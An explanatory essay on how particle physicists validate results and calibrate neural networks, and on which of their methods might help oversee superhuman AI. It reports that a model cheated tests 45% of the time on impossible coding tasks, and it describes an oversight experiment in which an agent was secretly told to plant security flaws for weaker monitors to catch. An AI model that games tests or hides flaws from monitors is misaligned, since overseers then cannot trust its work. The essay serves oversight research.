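# Particle physics methods for validating machine learning results, and which of them could help oversee superhuman AI

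## How physicists trust results that nobody can check one collision at a time

Particle physics is the study of the smallest known pieces of matter and the forces between them. Its main instruments are colliders, which accelerate particles and make them collide, and detectors, which record what comes out. The largest collider is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, where protons collide 40 million times a second. Physicists look for disagreements between the records of these collisions and the predictions of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces.

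Many of the particles physicists search for never reach the detector. A Higgs boson decays almost at once into lighter particles, and ordinary processes produce the same lighter particles far more often. Physicists call the record of one collision an event. The events they are looking for are called signal, and events from known processes that look the same are called background. No expert can look at a single event and say with certainty which it is. Physicists still announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, with some help from machine learning, and their colleagues accepted it because of the procedures used to establish it.

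People who supervise advanced AI systems face a related problem, because they increasingly have to accept or reject outputs they cannot verify directly. It is an open question whether the procedures of particle physics would help them, and answering it requires some knowledge of how physicists produce a collider result.

### From collisions to a count

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes a workflow that runs from data collection, through summary and modelling, to a statistical conclusion. The 2012 Higgs search at ATLAS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, illustrates this workflow well.

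No computer system could store every collision, so an automatic filter called the trigger keeps or discards each one within microseconds, using partial information. Discarded collisions can't be recovered, so physicists also record some collisions regardless of their content to see what the trigger does to ordinary data. *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) includes a search for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. For that search, the trigger kept only collisions with two clusters of energy above fixed thresholds.

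Software then reconstructs particles from the raw detector signals, and analysts apply stricter conditions, called the selection. For Higgs bosons that decay into four leptons (here electrons or muons), the ATLAS physicists required two pairs, each with two leptons of the same type and opposite charge. They also limited the leptons' energy and how much other activity could surround them. Any selection discards some of the events it is meant to find. In the 2012 data, this one kept about 36% of Higgs decays to four muons and 20% of those to four electrons.

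Some background events pass the selection, and the result depends on knowing how many. Physicists estimate the number partly from simulation, which follows each imaginary collision from impact to the detector's response, and partly from real data. The signal region is the part of the data where they look for the signal. A control region is a part with known content, which they use to test or correct the estimate. The ATLAS physicists made a control region by dropping some of their conditions on the leptons, which let in many more of the events that imitate a Higgs decay. They counted those events and used simulation to estimate how many would pass the full selection. For photon pairs, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of pairs at each mass, because background varies smoothly with mass while a new particle adds a bump at one mass.

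The last step is a statistical test that compares the number of events in the signal region with the number expected from background alone.

### An excess without a label

Suppose physicists expect 100 background events in the signal region and count 150. Counts of independent random events have a typical scatter, or standard deviation, of roughly the square root of their average. That is 10 here, so the excess of 50 is five standard deviations. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes such counts, puts the chance of background alone producing 150 or more events at about 1 in 500,000.

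The excess doesn't show which events are signal. If 50 of the 150 are signal and all 150 look alike, each has a one in three chance of being signal, so the best guess for each event is "background". Yet those 150 guesses are very unlikely to all be right. This depends on the sample size. With a tenth of the data, 10 events expected and 15 observed, the proportions are the same, but chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in twelve.

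Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, distinguishes classifying single events from testing the whole sample. Physicists classify events to enrich a sample with signal, and they tolerate many wrong labels. They base a claim of discovery on a test of the whole sample, with the null hypothesis that only known processes are present. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data that disagree with it at least as much as the observed data do.

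Physicists usually convert the p-value into a significance, measured in standard deviations, or sigma. The formula is Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. This means that the area under the curve more than Z standard deviations above its centre is p. Three sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 740, four sigma to 1 in 32,000 and five sigma to 1 in 3.5 million. For the invented counts, the exact calculation gives about 4.6 sigma, a little less than the quick rule of dividing by the square root.

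*Higgs in a box* (2022) warns against misreading a p-value of 1 in 3.5 million as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Cowan explains that calculating that probability also requires a prior, which is a degree of belief in the hypothesis before seeing the data.

In 2012, ATLAS physicists found 13 four-lepton events near a mass of 125 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), where they expected about 4.9 from background and 5.3 from a Higgs boson. They also expected only about 190 of some 59,000 photon pairs to come from Higgs bosons. Combining these searches with those for other decays gave a significance of 5.9 sigma, a p-value of 1.7 in a billion. Physicists could therefore claim a discovery even though nobody knows which of the 13 events came from Higgs bosons.

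### Why five sigma

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma or more. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) notes that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" below that level. Most other sciences accept far weaker evidence, often a p-value of 1 in 20.

Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the five-sigma threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who was trying to explain why so many newly claimed particles had failed to reappear. Rosenfeld estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year in their histograms. At that rate, chance alone yields several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Physicists can now correct for the number of places that one analysis searched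 (the trials factor), but the high threshold still provides a margin for all the searches elsewhere that nobody counts.

The five-sigma threshold also protects against misjudged uncertainties. When such uncertainties dominate an analysis, underestimating them by a factor of two can make a three-sigma effect look like six sigma, according to *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014). The paper still calls a single threshold for all experiments unreasonable, because a surprising claim should need more evidence than the observation of a process that theory already predicts. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) also objects to a single threshold and adds that many physicists apply the rule without knowing where it came from. The threshold reflects particle physicists' experience of how often they fooled themselves, so a field without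 such a record could copy the number but would have little reason to expect the same protection.

### Errors that more data do not shrink

The scatter of 10 around an expected 100 is a statistical uncertainty, which shrinks relative to the count as physicists collect more data. A systematic uncertainty is possible error from the method, detector or model that does not shrink with more data of the same kind. *Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019) gives the example of a particle's momentum, which physicists calculate from the curve of its track in a magnetic field. If their value for the field is slightly too high, every calculated momentum is too high as well, and averaging over a million tracks does not reduce the error.

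Suppose, in another invented example, that physicists expect 10,000 background events and observe 10,500. The statistical scatter is 100, so the excess looks like five sigma. But if the background estimate could be wrong by 5%, or 500 events, the excess is only about one sigma of the combined uncertainty. Collecting a hundred times more data would not help, because a 5% error in the background would grow in proportion to the excess.

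Barlow points out that measurements that share a systematic error still agree with one another, so the usual tests of fit cannot reveal the error's size. Physicists have to estimate it by other means, such as a separate calibration experiment or a comparison of rival models.

Barlow also distinguishes uncertainties from mistakes. Reading 12.3 volts as 12.4 on a meter accurate to 0.1 volts is ordinary uncertainty, while reading it as 124 is a mistake, which error bars don't account for. To find mistakes, analysts repeat the work with changes that should not affect the result, such as using half the data, reversing the magnet, or fitting the curve another way. Passing these checks makes colleagues more willing to believe an analysis, though it does not prove the analysis correct.

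### Where neural networks enter

Physicists now use neural networks at every stage of this work. Some networks help the trigger. Others imitate the full detector simulation, which takes one to ten seconds per event, and can run a thousand or more times faster. The oldest use is selecting events. The best possible test for telling signal from background compares how probable an event's measurements are under each. Physicists cannot calculate those probabilities directly, but they can simulate any number of events of both kinds and train a network to tell them apart. The network then scores each real event, and analysts keep the events above a chosen threshold.

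Without machine learning, the Higgs measurements would have needed between 15% and 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity, according to a review that Malone cites in *AI's black box problem*. But physicists have been cautious with it. The ATLAS team used a neural network to identify photons in its 2011 data, but went back to simple fixed conditions for the newly recorded 2012 data to be sure of reliable performance.

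Physicists can tolerate a network that nobody can interpret in this role because its errors increase the amount of data they need but don't make a discovery less valid, provided that they know how much signal and background the network lets through. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich compare a network that keeps 80% of the signal with one that keeps 60%. At equal background, the weaker network needs about 1.8 times as much data to reach the same significance.

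If a network has picked up on a flaw in the simulation, real background events may pass it more often than simulated ones did. If 150 then pass when physicists predicted 100, the result looks exactly like the discovery in the invented example. Physicists therefore have to measure a network's error rates on real data, though they can do so without knowing why it scores any event as it does. The theorist David Sutherland told Malone that he would put reproducibility ahead of interpretability. But when a network flags events merely as unusual, without looking for a particular signal, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich consider an explanation essential, because both new physics and a faulty detector can produce a small p-value.

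### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system that may outperform its supervisors at the task. The overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI system that must decide whether to accept an output. The term dates to 2016, when Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) moved the emphasis to systems more capable than their overseers.

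Bowman and colleagues also ran an early experiment in which participants answered questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant. Specialists could answer the questions, but unaided participants and the AI models of the day often got them wrong. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it. The researchers could tell this only because they had the right answers, which a real overseer would not have.

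Since then researchers have proposed several protocols. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Other methods build the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones, or train a strong model on labels from a weak one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This is evidence for debate over consultancy, but not over the other methods. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers the case for debate mainly theoretical and finds it too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists scalable oversight as a subject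 of research.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one of these protocols in production. This comes from the paper's review of earlier work, not a survey of the labs, and a lab could use such a protocol without publishing that it does. The paper also argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and people cannot read it as fast as AI produces it.

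### Outputs with and without their own check

Some AI outputs can be checked by a program. A mathematical proof written in the language of Lean, a proof-checking program, either passes or fails, regardless of who or what wrote it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An overseer has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but can leave the rest to Lean. A good set of tests provides a similar but weaker check on computer code.

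Most research is harder to check than particle physics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific work. The developers of 83% of them had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. Conceptual work is harder still to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that evaluating it depends largely on people thinking about it, which is a weaker check than a measurable score.

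Physics analyses have no built-in check. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich contrast them with Lean proofs, because the correctness of a physics analysis is a matter of probability and often becomes clear only in hindsight. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) reports that agents have made relatively standard measurements, but warns that an agent may leave out a systematic uncertainty or choose a selection that biases the result, in an analysis that looks correct. Physicists have decades of practice at catching such errors in one another's work, and overseers of AI might borrow their methods.

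### Science as a model for oversight

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has suggested a more general version of the idea. Scalable oversight needs a way to get true answers out of a model when no human knows or can verify them, and science has repeatedly found truths that nobody knew beforehand. He asks which of science's mechanisms have a counterpart in AI training. One is testing whether an idea solves a practical problem or predicts the result of an experiment. Another is peer review, which he compares to training a model against an automated grader, and he groups debate with it. He is sceptical of peer review because he thinks pressure to please reviewers has led whole disciplines to manipulate their statistics until something interesting appears. He has more trust in researchers who care about a problem, work on it for a long time and share what they find, and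 in markets, which reward good predictions before the outcome is known.

Several people who replied to him thought this too kind to science. One argued that scientific hierarchies do little to prevent lying and depend on their members' good faith, and described colleagues who had learned to omit awkward details and oversell their results. Another pointed out that researchers seldom have to publish their data or calculations, so fraud is easy and is exposed late. If they are right, the analogy is weakest where oversight needs it, because nobody can assume that an AI system is acting in good faith. Another objection was that experiments and markets don't help in philosophy, where an AI system could seem competent to most people without being so. A researcher who works on market mechanisms for AI mathematics added that agents who reward one another's judgments may settle on a shared scheme that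 isn't tied to the truth. Including a small, steady supply of questions with testable answers might prevent this, though the researcher had not yet tested that hypothesis.

Particle physics works with something close to that trickle. Nature does not reveal whether a bump was real until somebody takes more data, so physicists make up problems to which they know the answer and run the analysis on those. Their procedures guard mainly against honest self-deception, and a determined cheat could get round several of them. They also rely on conditions that collider physics largely meets and that an AI system may not:

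- **Samples with known truth.** Simulated collisions and control regions let physicists count an analysis's errors.
- **A method that analysts can freeze.** The ATLAS physicists fixed their main selections before they looked at the 2012 data.
- **A null hypothesis that somebody can model.** Known physics predicts how many background events to expect.
- **Independent second measurements.** Another team can look for the same particle with a different detector.
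- **An object that does not react to tests.** Protons collide in the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

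## Measuring the errors of a neural network without understanding it

Physicists treat a neural network's score as another measured quantity, like an energy or an angle. If they know how many background events should pass a threshold on that score, the p-value they calculate from the number of events that pass is correct regardless of what the network has learned.

Suppose a network has learned nothing and scores events at random. If analysts keep the higher-scoring half of the events in the earlier invented example, they would expect 50 background events instead of 100, and 25 signal events instead of 50. They would count about 75 events, an excess of about 3.5 standard deviations instead of five, so the search would be less sensitive. If there were no signal, they would count about 50, and chance would produce an excess of five standard deviations no more often than before.

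*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) makes the same point about analyses that sort events by score into a histogram. Imperfect training does not bias the measured value or make the stated uncertainty wrong if physicists know how many events to expect in each bin.

### From simulation to a correction factor

*Development and performance of a transformer-based lepton isolation algorithm* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes PLIT, a recent example of a network trained on simulated events. Many searches need leptons that come from W or Z bosons, but far more leptons come from the decay of particles made of quarks. In an early ATLAS measurement of Higgs bosons produced together with top quarks, these unwanted leptons caused the largest systematic uncertainty. PLIT distinguishes the two kinds using data on the lepton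 and up to 40 particle tracks around it. ATLAS physicists trained it on simulated pairs of top quarks, whose decays produce both kinds of lepton.

PLIT estimates the probability that a lepton is a wanted one. The physicists choose thresholds for this estimate and measure, in real collisions, what fraction of wanted leptons passes each one, so they don't have to assume the estimate is accurate.

Physicists can reduce some differences between simulation and data during training. At CMS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, they did this for a network that identifies tau leptons, heavier relatives of the electron (*Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*, CMS Collaboration, 2025). They added a second network to distinguish real collisions from simulated ones, and trained the main network to rely on features that make this difficult.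 They also removed the coordinates of one point on the main track from the inputs, because they were wrong in the simulation. They still had to measure the finished network's performance on real data.

Real leptons carry no labels, so physicists need some that they can identify without using the network. They get these from Z bosons, some of which decay into an electron and its antiparticle with a combined mass near 91 GeV. *Electron efficiency measurements with the ATLAS detector* (2016) describes the procedure, called tag-and-probe. Physicists apply strict conditions to one electron, the tag, and use the other, the probe, for the measurement. If the pair's mass is close to that of a Z boson, the probe is very probably a real electron too. After correcting for the few pairs that match by chance, they calculate the efficiency as the fraction of probes that pass the selection. At low energies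 they use a lighter particle, the J/psi, which also decays into electron pairs.

The efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation gives a correction factor, which physicists apply to every simulated lepton.

### A worked example

Suppose the simulation predicts that a network keeps 80% of real electrons. Analysts find 10,000 probes in the data, of which 8,400 pass, so the measured efficiency is 84%, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points. The correction factor is 0.84 / 0.80 = 1.05. If different ways of subtracting the chance pairs change the factor by 0.01, its total uncertainty is about 0.011.

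The analysts now search for a new particle in events with two electrons. The uncorrected simulation predicts 1,000 background events and they count 1,100 events, which looks like an excess of more than three sigma. But the correction applies to each of the two electrons in a background event, which raises the prediction to 1,000 × 1.05², or about 1,103, and removes the excess.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Any error in the factor affects both electrons, so the expected count is uncertain by about 2%, or 23 events. Combined with the statistical scatter of 33, this gives a standard deviation of about 40. A five-sigma claim would now require an excess of about 200 events, instead of the 160 calculated from the uncorrected simulation.

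Real corrections are usually no larger than this. *Electron efficiency in LHC Run-2 with the ATLAS experiment* (2024) gives an efficiency of about 80% for electrons below 40 GeV and 93% above 80 GeV with the loosest selection. The correction factors, which ATLAS physicists measured separately in 234 ranges of energy and direction, are within 5% of one. These selections use a simpler statistical method than a neural network, but the corrections are measured the same way. The simulation can be wrong in either direction. In *Precise measurement of the tt̄ production cross-section and lepton differential distributions* (2025), the simulated efficiency was about 1.5% too low for low-momentum electrons and 1% too high for muons.

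Tag-and-probe measures how many real leptons a network accepts. To measure how many fake leptons it accepts, physicists need a control region rich in fakes.

Physicists can test coverage by simulating many repetitions of the experiment with a known true value, analysing each one, and counting how often the stated interval contains that value. If an interval that should contain it 68% of the time does so only 60% of the time, the stated uncertainties are too small.

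### When the score itself enters the result

In 2024 ATLAS physicists published a measurement that depends on neural networks much more directly. Most Higgs bosons have a mass very close to 125 GeV, but a small fraction are produced "off-shell", with a much larger effective mass. Physicists can compare the off-shell and ordinary production rates to calculate the Higgs boson's width, which is inversely related to its lifetime, assuming no unknown physics affects the two rates differently. The Standard Model predicts a width of about 4.1 MeV. Physicists cannot measure a width that small directly because the detector blurs masses by 1.5 to 3 GeV, hundreds of times more.

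Off-shell Higgs bosons can decay into two Z bosons, but the same collisions also produce pairs of Z bosons without a Higgs boson. The two processes interfere, partly cancelling each other, so the data do not change in proportion to the strength of the signal, and no single score is best for testing every possible strength.

*Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) therefore uses neural simulation-based inference, in which networks estimate how probable each event is under different hypotheses. For each physical process, the physicists trained networks to tell its simulated events from a fixed reference sample, using 14 measurements per event. With equal amounts of both, the ideal score is

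s = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probability densities of the event under the process and under the reference. Rearranging gives p₁ / p₀ = s / (1 − s), so a score of 0.8 means that the event is four times as probable under the process as under the reference. The physicists added up these ratios for all the processes, with weights that depend on the assumed signal strength. Multiplying the results for all events told them how well each signal strength fits the whole dataset.

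This method uses the value of the score in the calculation, so networks that return 0.8 where 0.7 is correct can shift the measured signal strength. The histogram in an ordinary search protects against this, because a wrong score there puts an event in a less useful bin.

The physicists therefore tested the networks much more thoroughly than usual. They checked that the scores were calibrated, so that about 80% of the simulated events scoring near 0.8 really came from the process in question. They used the estimated ratios to reweight events simulated at one signal strength, and confirmed that the reweighted events matched events simulated at another strength, even in quantities the networks had not received as inputs. They also trained another network to tell the two sets of events apart, and it could not. For each ratio they averaged 100 to 700 networks, none of which scored an event it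 had been trained on, and used the spread among the networks to estimate the uncertainty from limited training data. Finally, they recovered known signal strengths from simulated datasets, including one in which a different program had simulated the main background.

The physicists used real data from the control region, which consists of events that look least like signal, to measure how much the simulated background needed correcting. The fitted corrections raise the main background by 12% in events without jets (sprays of particles from a quark or gluon) and lower it by about 14% in events with two or more. The usual formulas for uncertainties do not hold when processes interfere, so the physicists derived their intervals from simulated repetitions of the experiment.

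The older analysis of the same events used a histogram and had an expected significance of 0.5 sigma, which the new method raised to 1.3. The observed significance rose from 0.8 to 2.5 sigma, but part of that was luck, since a result at least this strong would occur only about 11% of the time if the Standard Model is right. The expected values are therefore a better measure of the method's improvement. Adding a second decay channel brought the observed significance to 3.7 sigma, which is still short of a discovery.

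### How calibration fails

Suppose a network accepts 1% of impostors in the control region, and the signal region contains 10,000 impostors. Physicists would expect 100 of them to pass. If the impostors in the signal region are slightly different and 1.5% pass, the 50 extra events look like a discovery. A larger control region would measure the 1% more precisely, but the prediction would still be too low. To catch such a difference, physicists often test the prediction first in an intermediate region, which is closer to the signal region but contains little signal.

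PLIT's calibration involves a step of this kind. Nearby particles affect the network's score, and Z decays tend to be cleaner than the crowded events in which physicists want to use it. A correction factor from Z decays is right for crowded events only if the simulation is off by about the same proportion in both.

Physicists sometimes have to extrapolate beyond their calibration data. For example, Z decays provide few electrons above about 150 GeV. *Electron reconstruction and identification in the ATLAS experiment* (2019) describes how ATLAS physicists measured identification factors up to 250 GeV and applied them to all higher energies.

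A network can also learn a flaw in the simulation, because it is trained to use any difference between simulated signal and simulated background, even one that does not exist in nature. Comparing simulation with data one quantity at a time may not reveal the flaw, because the network can use combinations of quantities that nobody has plotted. Most of the tests in the off-shell analysis would miss it too, because the calibration, reweighting and second-network tests all assume the simulation is correct and only check whether the networks learned it correctly.

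The ATLAS methods paper acknowledges that neural inference shares this problem with older methods. Physicists guard against it by giving the fit an adjustable parameter for each known source of error, constrained by separate measurements where possible. The off-shell analysis had 127 such parameters. If the fit constrains one of them much more tightly than the separate measurement does, the error model may be too simple. This approach protects only against the sources of error that physicists thought to include.

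### Acceptance thresholds for AI outputs

An overseer can copy the simplest version of this procedure. Suppose a weaker AI reviewer scores a model's answers to 1,000 questions with known answers, and the overseer accepts the model's answers that score above a threshold. If 400 pass and 8 of them are wrong, the error rate among accepted answers is 2%, with an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points. The overseer does not need to understand the model or the reviewer. The estimate applies to new questions only if they resemble the test questions and the model did not see the test answers in training.

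Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method that adjusts the threshold as an agent works, so the new tasks do not have to resemble the old ones. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores for each action differ from their scores for the fallback. It then selects the action with the highest value of

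usefulness − λ × difference from the fallback,

where λ sets the degree of caution. After each step, λ changes by η × (loss − α). The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe step, α is the failure rate that the overseer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments.

With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe steps to undo one failure. If more than one step in 20 fails, λ keeps rising until the agent always chooses the fallback. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

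α + ((λ_max − λ_start) / η + 1) / n,

where λ_max is the level of caution at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent meets, but it makes these assumptions:

- The method learns the exact loss after every step.
- A fallback with zero loss is available in every situation.
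- The overseers' scores distinguish every other proposed action from the fallback.
- The numbers of possible situations and actions are finite.
- λ does not start more than η above λ_max.

The overseers do not have to be good judges. Like a weak network in a particle search, weak overseers mainly reduce usefulness, although control may also take longer to establish. If the agent rates a harmful action 0.5 higher than the fallback and the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.01, λ has to reach 50 before the agent gives up the action. If λ starts at zero and η = 0.3, the bound allows the average failure rate over the first 1,000 steps to be up to 17 percentage points above the target.

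Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the proposed code and four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the method accepted flawed code in 5.0% of cases, and with a target of 20% it did so in 17.0%. At the 5% target, however, the accepted code solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% for always choosing the least thorough solution.

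The researchers knew which solutions contained a flaw because they had arranged for the flaws themselves. In real use, someone has to discover each failure, and there is no one to do this for outputs that experts cannot verify. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee survives delays of limited length and random errors that average out to zero. It can fail if the judge consistently misses the same kind of failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, the method can hold the rate of detected failures at 5% while the true rate settles near 10%. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

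### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Critics of plans to automate alignment research argue that good performance on checkable tasks need not carry over to uncheckable ones. Suppose researchers want an AI agent to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. They cannot easily tell whether a design is good, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can check. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent can predict their results perfectly and still design poor experiments. Researchers also cannot measure how well the skill carries over, because that would require judging the designs.

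The critics also give reasons to expect the errors on uncheckable tasks to differ from those on checkable ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. Some future arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. A related concern is that many pieces of evidence may share the same hidden flaw.

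There is some evidence that error rates change with difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. An overseer who had measured cheating only on solvable tasks could have badly underestimated this rate.

In particle physics terms, the checkable tasks are a control region and the uncheckable ones are the signal region. Physicists also have to extrapolate from one to the other, but they have a theory that connects them. An electron from a Z boson is the same kind of object as an electron from an undiscovered particle, and known physics predicts how a detector responds to an electron of any energy. Physicists therefore need the calibration data only to correct that prediction. Correction factors within 5% of 1 are evidence that the prediction was already nearly right. Physicists can also compare calibrations where they overlap,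 as those from J/psi and Z decays do for electrons between 15 and 20 GeV.

No comparable theory predicts how an AI model's error rate changes between writing code and judging what an experiment implies about honesty. An overseer who applies a measured error rate to work that can't be checked therefore assumes a correction factor of one and has no way to estimate its uncertainty. The critics suggest either developing a theory of how skills generalise between tasks or finding better ways to judge the hard tasks directly.

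Researchers could also run experiments on tasks that specialists can judge but other people cannot. They could measure a model's error rate on the questions that non-specialists can check, use it to predict the rate on the rest, and ask specialists for the true rate. If the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate were similar across many fields, overseers would have a rough correction factor. Applying it to work that no specialist can judge would still be an extrapolation. Physicists also extrapolate when they use a calibration from 250 GeV at much higher energies, but they have a theory of what happens there, which overseers would lack.

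## Blind analysis: hiding the answer until the method is fixed

Calibration measures a network's errors, but physicists also decide which events to keep, which corrections to apply and when to stop checking. If they can see the result while making these choices, they may unknowingly push it towards the value they expect. Physicists call this experimenter's bias, and they guard against it with blind analysis, which hides the result until they have fixed their method.

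In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman (2005) point out that nobody can estimate the size of this bias. Physicists can include the effect of a poorly known magnetic field in their systematic uncertainty, but they can't do the same for the effect of their own preconceptions. They therefore have to prevent the bias instead of correcting for it.

### How seeing the result biases it

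The most common form of experimenter bias is probably stopping bias. Analysts look for mistakes when a result surprises them, and may well find some, but they stop looking and publish when the result agrees with their expectations. The mistakes that remain therefore tend to be ones that bring the result closer to the expected value.

Bias can also enter through the event selection. Analysts can often move a threshold over a wide range with little effect on the search's sensitivity. But each setting lets in slightly different events, so the measured value shifts a little, and analysts who can see it may choose the setting that gives the value they prefer.

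Klein and Roodman calculate how small preferences add up. Suppose 2,500 background events lie in the region of a possible signal, and analysts apply ten conditions that should each keep 90% of them. About 872 events should remain. If each condition keeps 1% more events in that region than it should, 963 remain, an excess of about three sigma without any signal. Klein and Roodman add that biasing ten conditions this much would take some effort or an unlucky fluctuation at the start.

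Searches for very rare processes are more vulnerable to bias, because a handful of events can decide the result. Nearly every event has something unusual about it, so analysts who inspect events one at a time can find a reason to discard one they don't want or keep one they do.

### Evidence from measured constants

Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s were about 17 km/s too low, although they used different techniques. A later study suggested that the investigators had searched for errors until their results were close to the accepted value, then stopped.

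Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in just over 80 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average published before it and with the value accepted in 2004. Their chi-squared test divides each measurement's distance from the reference value by the measurement's uncertainty, squares the result, and adds up the squares. If the uncertainties are right, the total should be close to the number of measurements. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the 2004 values, so the measurements agreed better with what physicists believed at the time than with the values accepted later.

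Klein and Roodman do not consider this proof. They chose the four quantities themselves, and they note that several experiments could have shared a technique with an unknown flaw, which would produce the same pattern.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) tells a story about the physicist Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had applied several corrections to its data and chosen which experimental runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published nothing more on free quarks.

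### The hidden signal box

Klein and Roodman date the modern practice to about 1990 and an experiment called E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Its physicists were looking for a kaon that decays into a muon and an electron, which would violate a conservation rule. The method has four steps:

1. Physicists work out where the signal would appear. For E791, this was a small box in a plot of two quantities, the combined mass of the two particles and their momentum at right angles to the beam.
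2. They hide all events inside the box.
3. They use simulation and the events outside the box to choose their selection and predict how much background the box contains.
4. They fix the selection and open the box.

The E791 physicists found no events in the box, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay happens.

The method works only if physicists know where the signal would be and can predict the background without looking inside the box. They usually make the box larger than they expect to need, because they can shrink it later but cannot extend it over data they have already seen. If a particle's mass is unknown, there is no obvious place for a box, but physicists can still fix their selection in advance, as the ATLAS team did for its main selections in 2012.

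### The hidden offset

A precise measurement often uses millions of signal events, and analysts have to study them to understand the detector. They can hide the final number instead of the events. Physicists on the KTeV experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, did this when they measured a small difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. They aimed for an uncertainty of 1 to 2 ten-thousandths. Theoretical predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15, and two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 sigma.

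The KTeV program displayed

hidden value = s × real value + C,

where s was either +1 or −1 and C was a random number, typically up to about 60 units in either direction. The program chose both and kept them hidden.

Suppose the real value is 20, s is −1 and C is 35, so the program displays 15. If a correction raises the real value to 22, the display falls to 13. The analysts can see that the correction matters, but they do not know whether it brings the result closer to a prediction. The KTeV physicists had to reveal s early to finish studying their systematic uncertainties, but they kept C hidden until a week before they announced the result.

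Two teams can also use this method to check each other. Each team works with its own offset, and both switch to a shared offset when they want to compare results. They can then find out whether they agree without learning the answer.

A hidden offset does not help if a plot reveals the answer. Physicists on the BaBar experiment in California measured a difference between B mesons and their antiparticles that was visible in the decay times. So they flipped and shifted the times in their plots and did not draw the fitted curve over the data.

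### A clock with a secret frequency

The KTeV experimenters chose the seed for the random number generator that produced their offset, so the method relied on nobody working out the offset. A stricter approach leaves a necessary piece of information out of the data. When Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1932, he needed an angle of about 340 degrees in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to that but not exact, and did not learn its true value until he had finished the rest of the analysis. In a 1985 test of gravity at the University of California, Irvine, physicists knew one of their weights only to within 1%, and somebody outside the group kept the exact figure.

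The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used a clock whose exact frequency was kept secret from the analysts. Muons behave like tiny magnets, and their direction rotates as they circle in a magnetic field. The rate of rotation shows how far a property called g differs from 2. That difference depends on every kind of particle that can briefly appear around the muon, so a disagreement with the predicted value could be a sign of unknown particles. To calculate the difference, physicists need the muons' frequency and the frequency of protons in the same field, which gives the field's strength. In an earlier version of the experiment at Brookhaven, separate groups analysed the two frequencies, each with its own hidden offset, and combined them only when both had finished.

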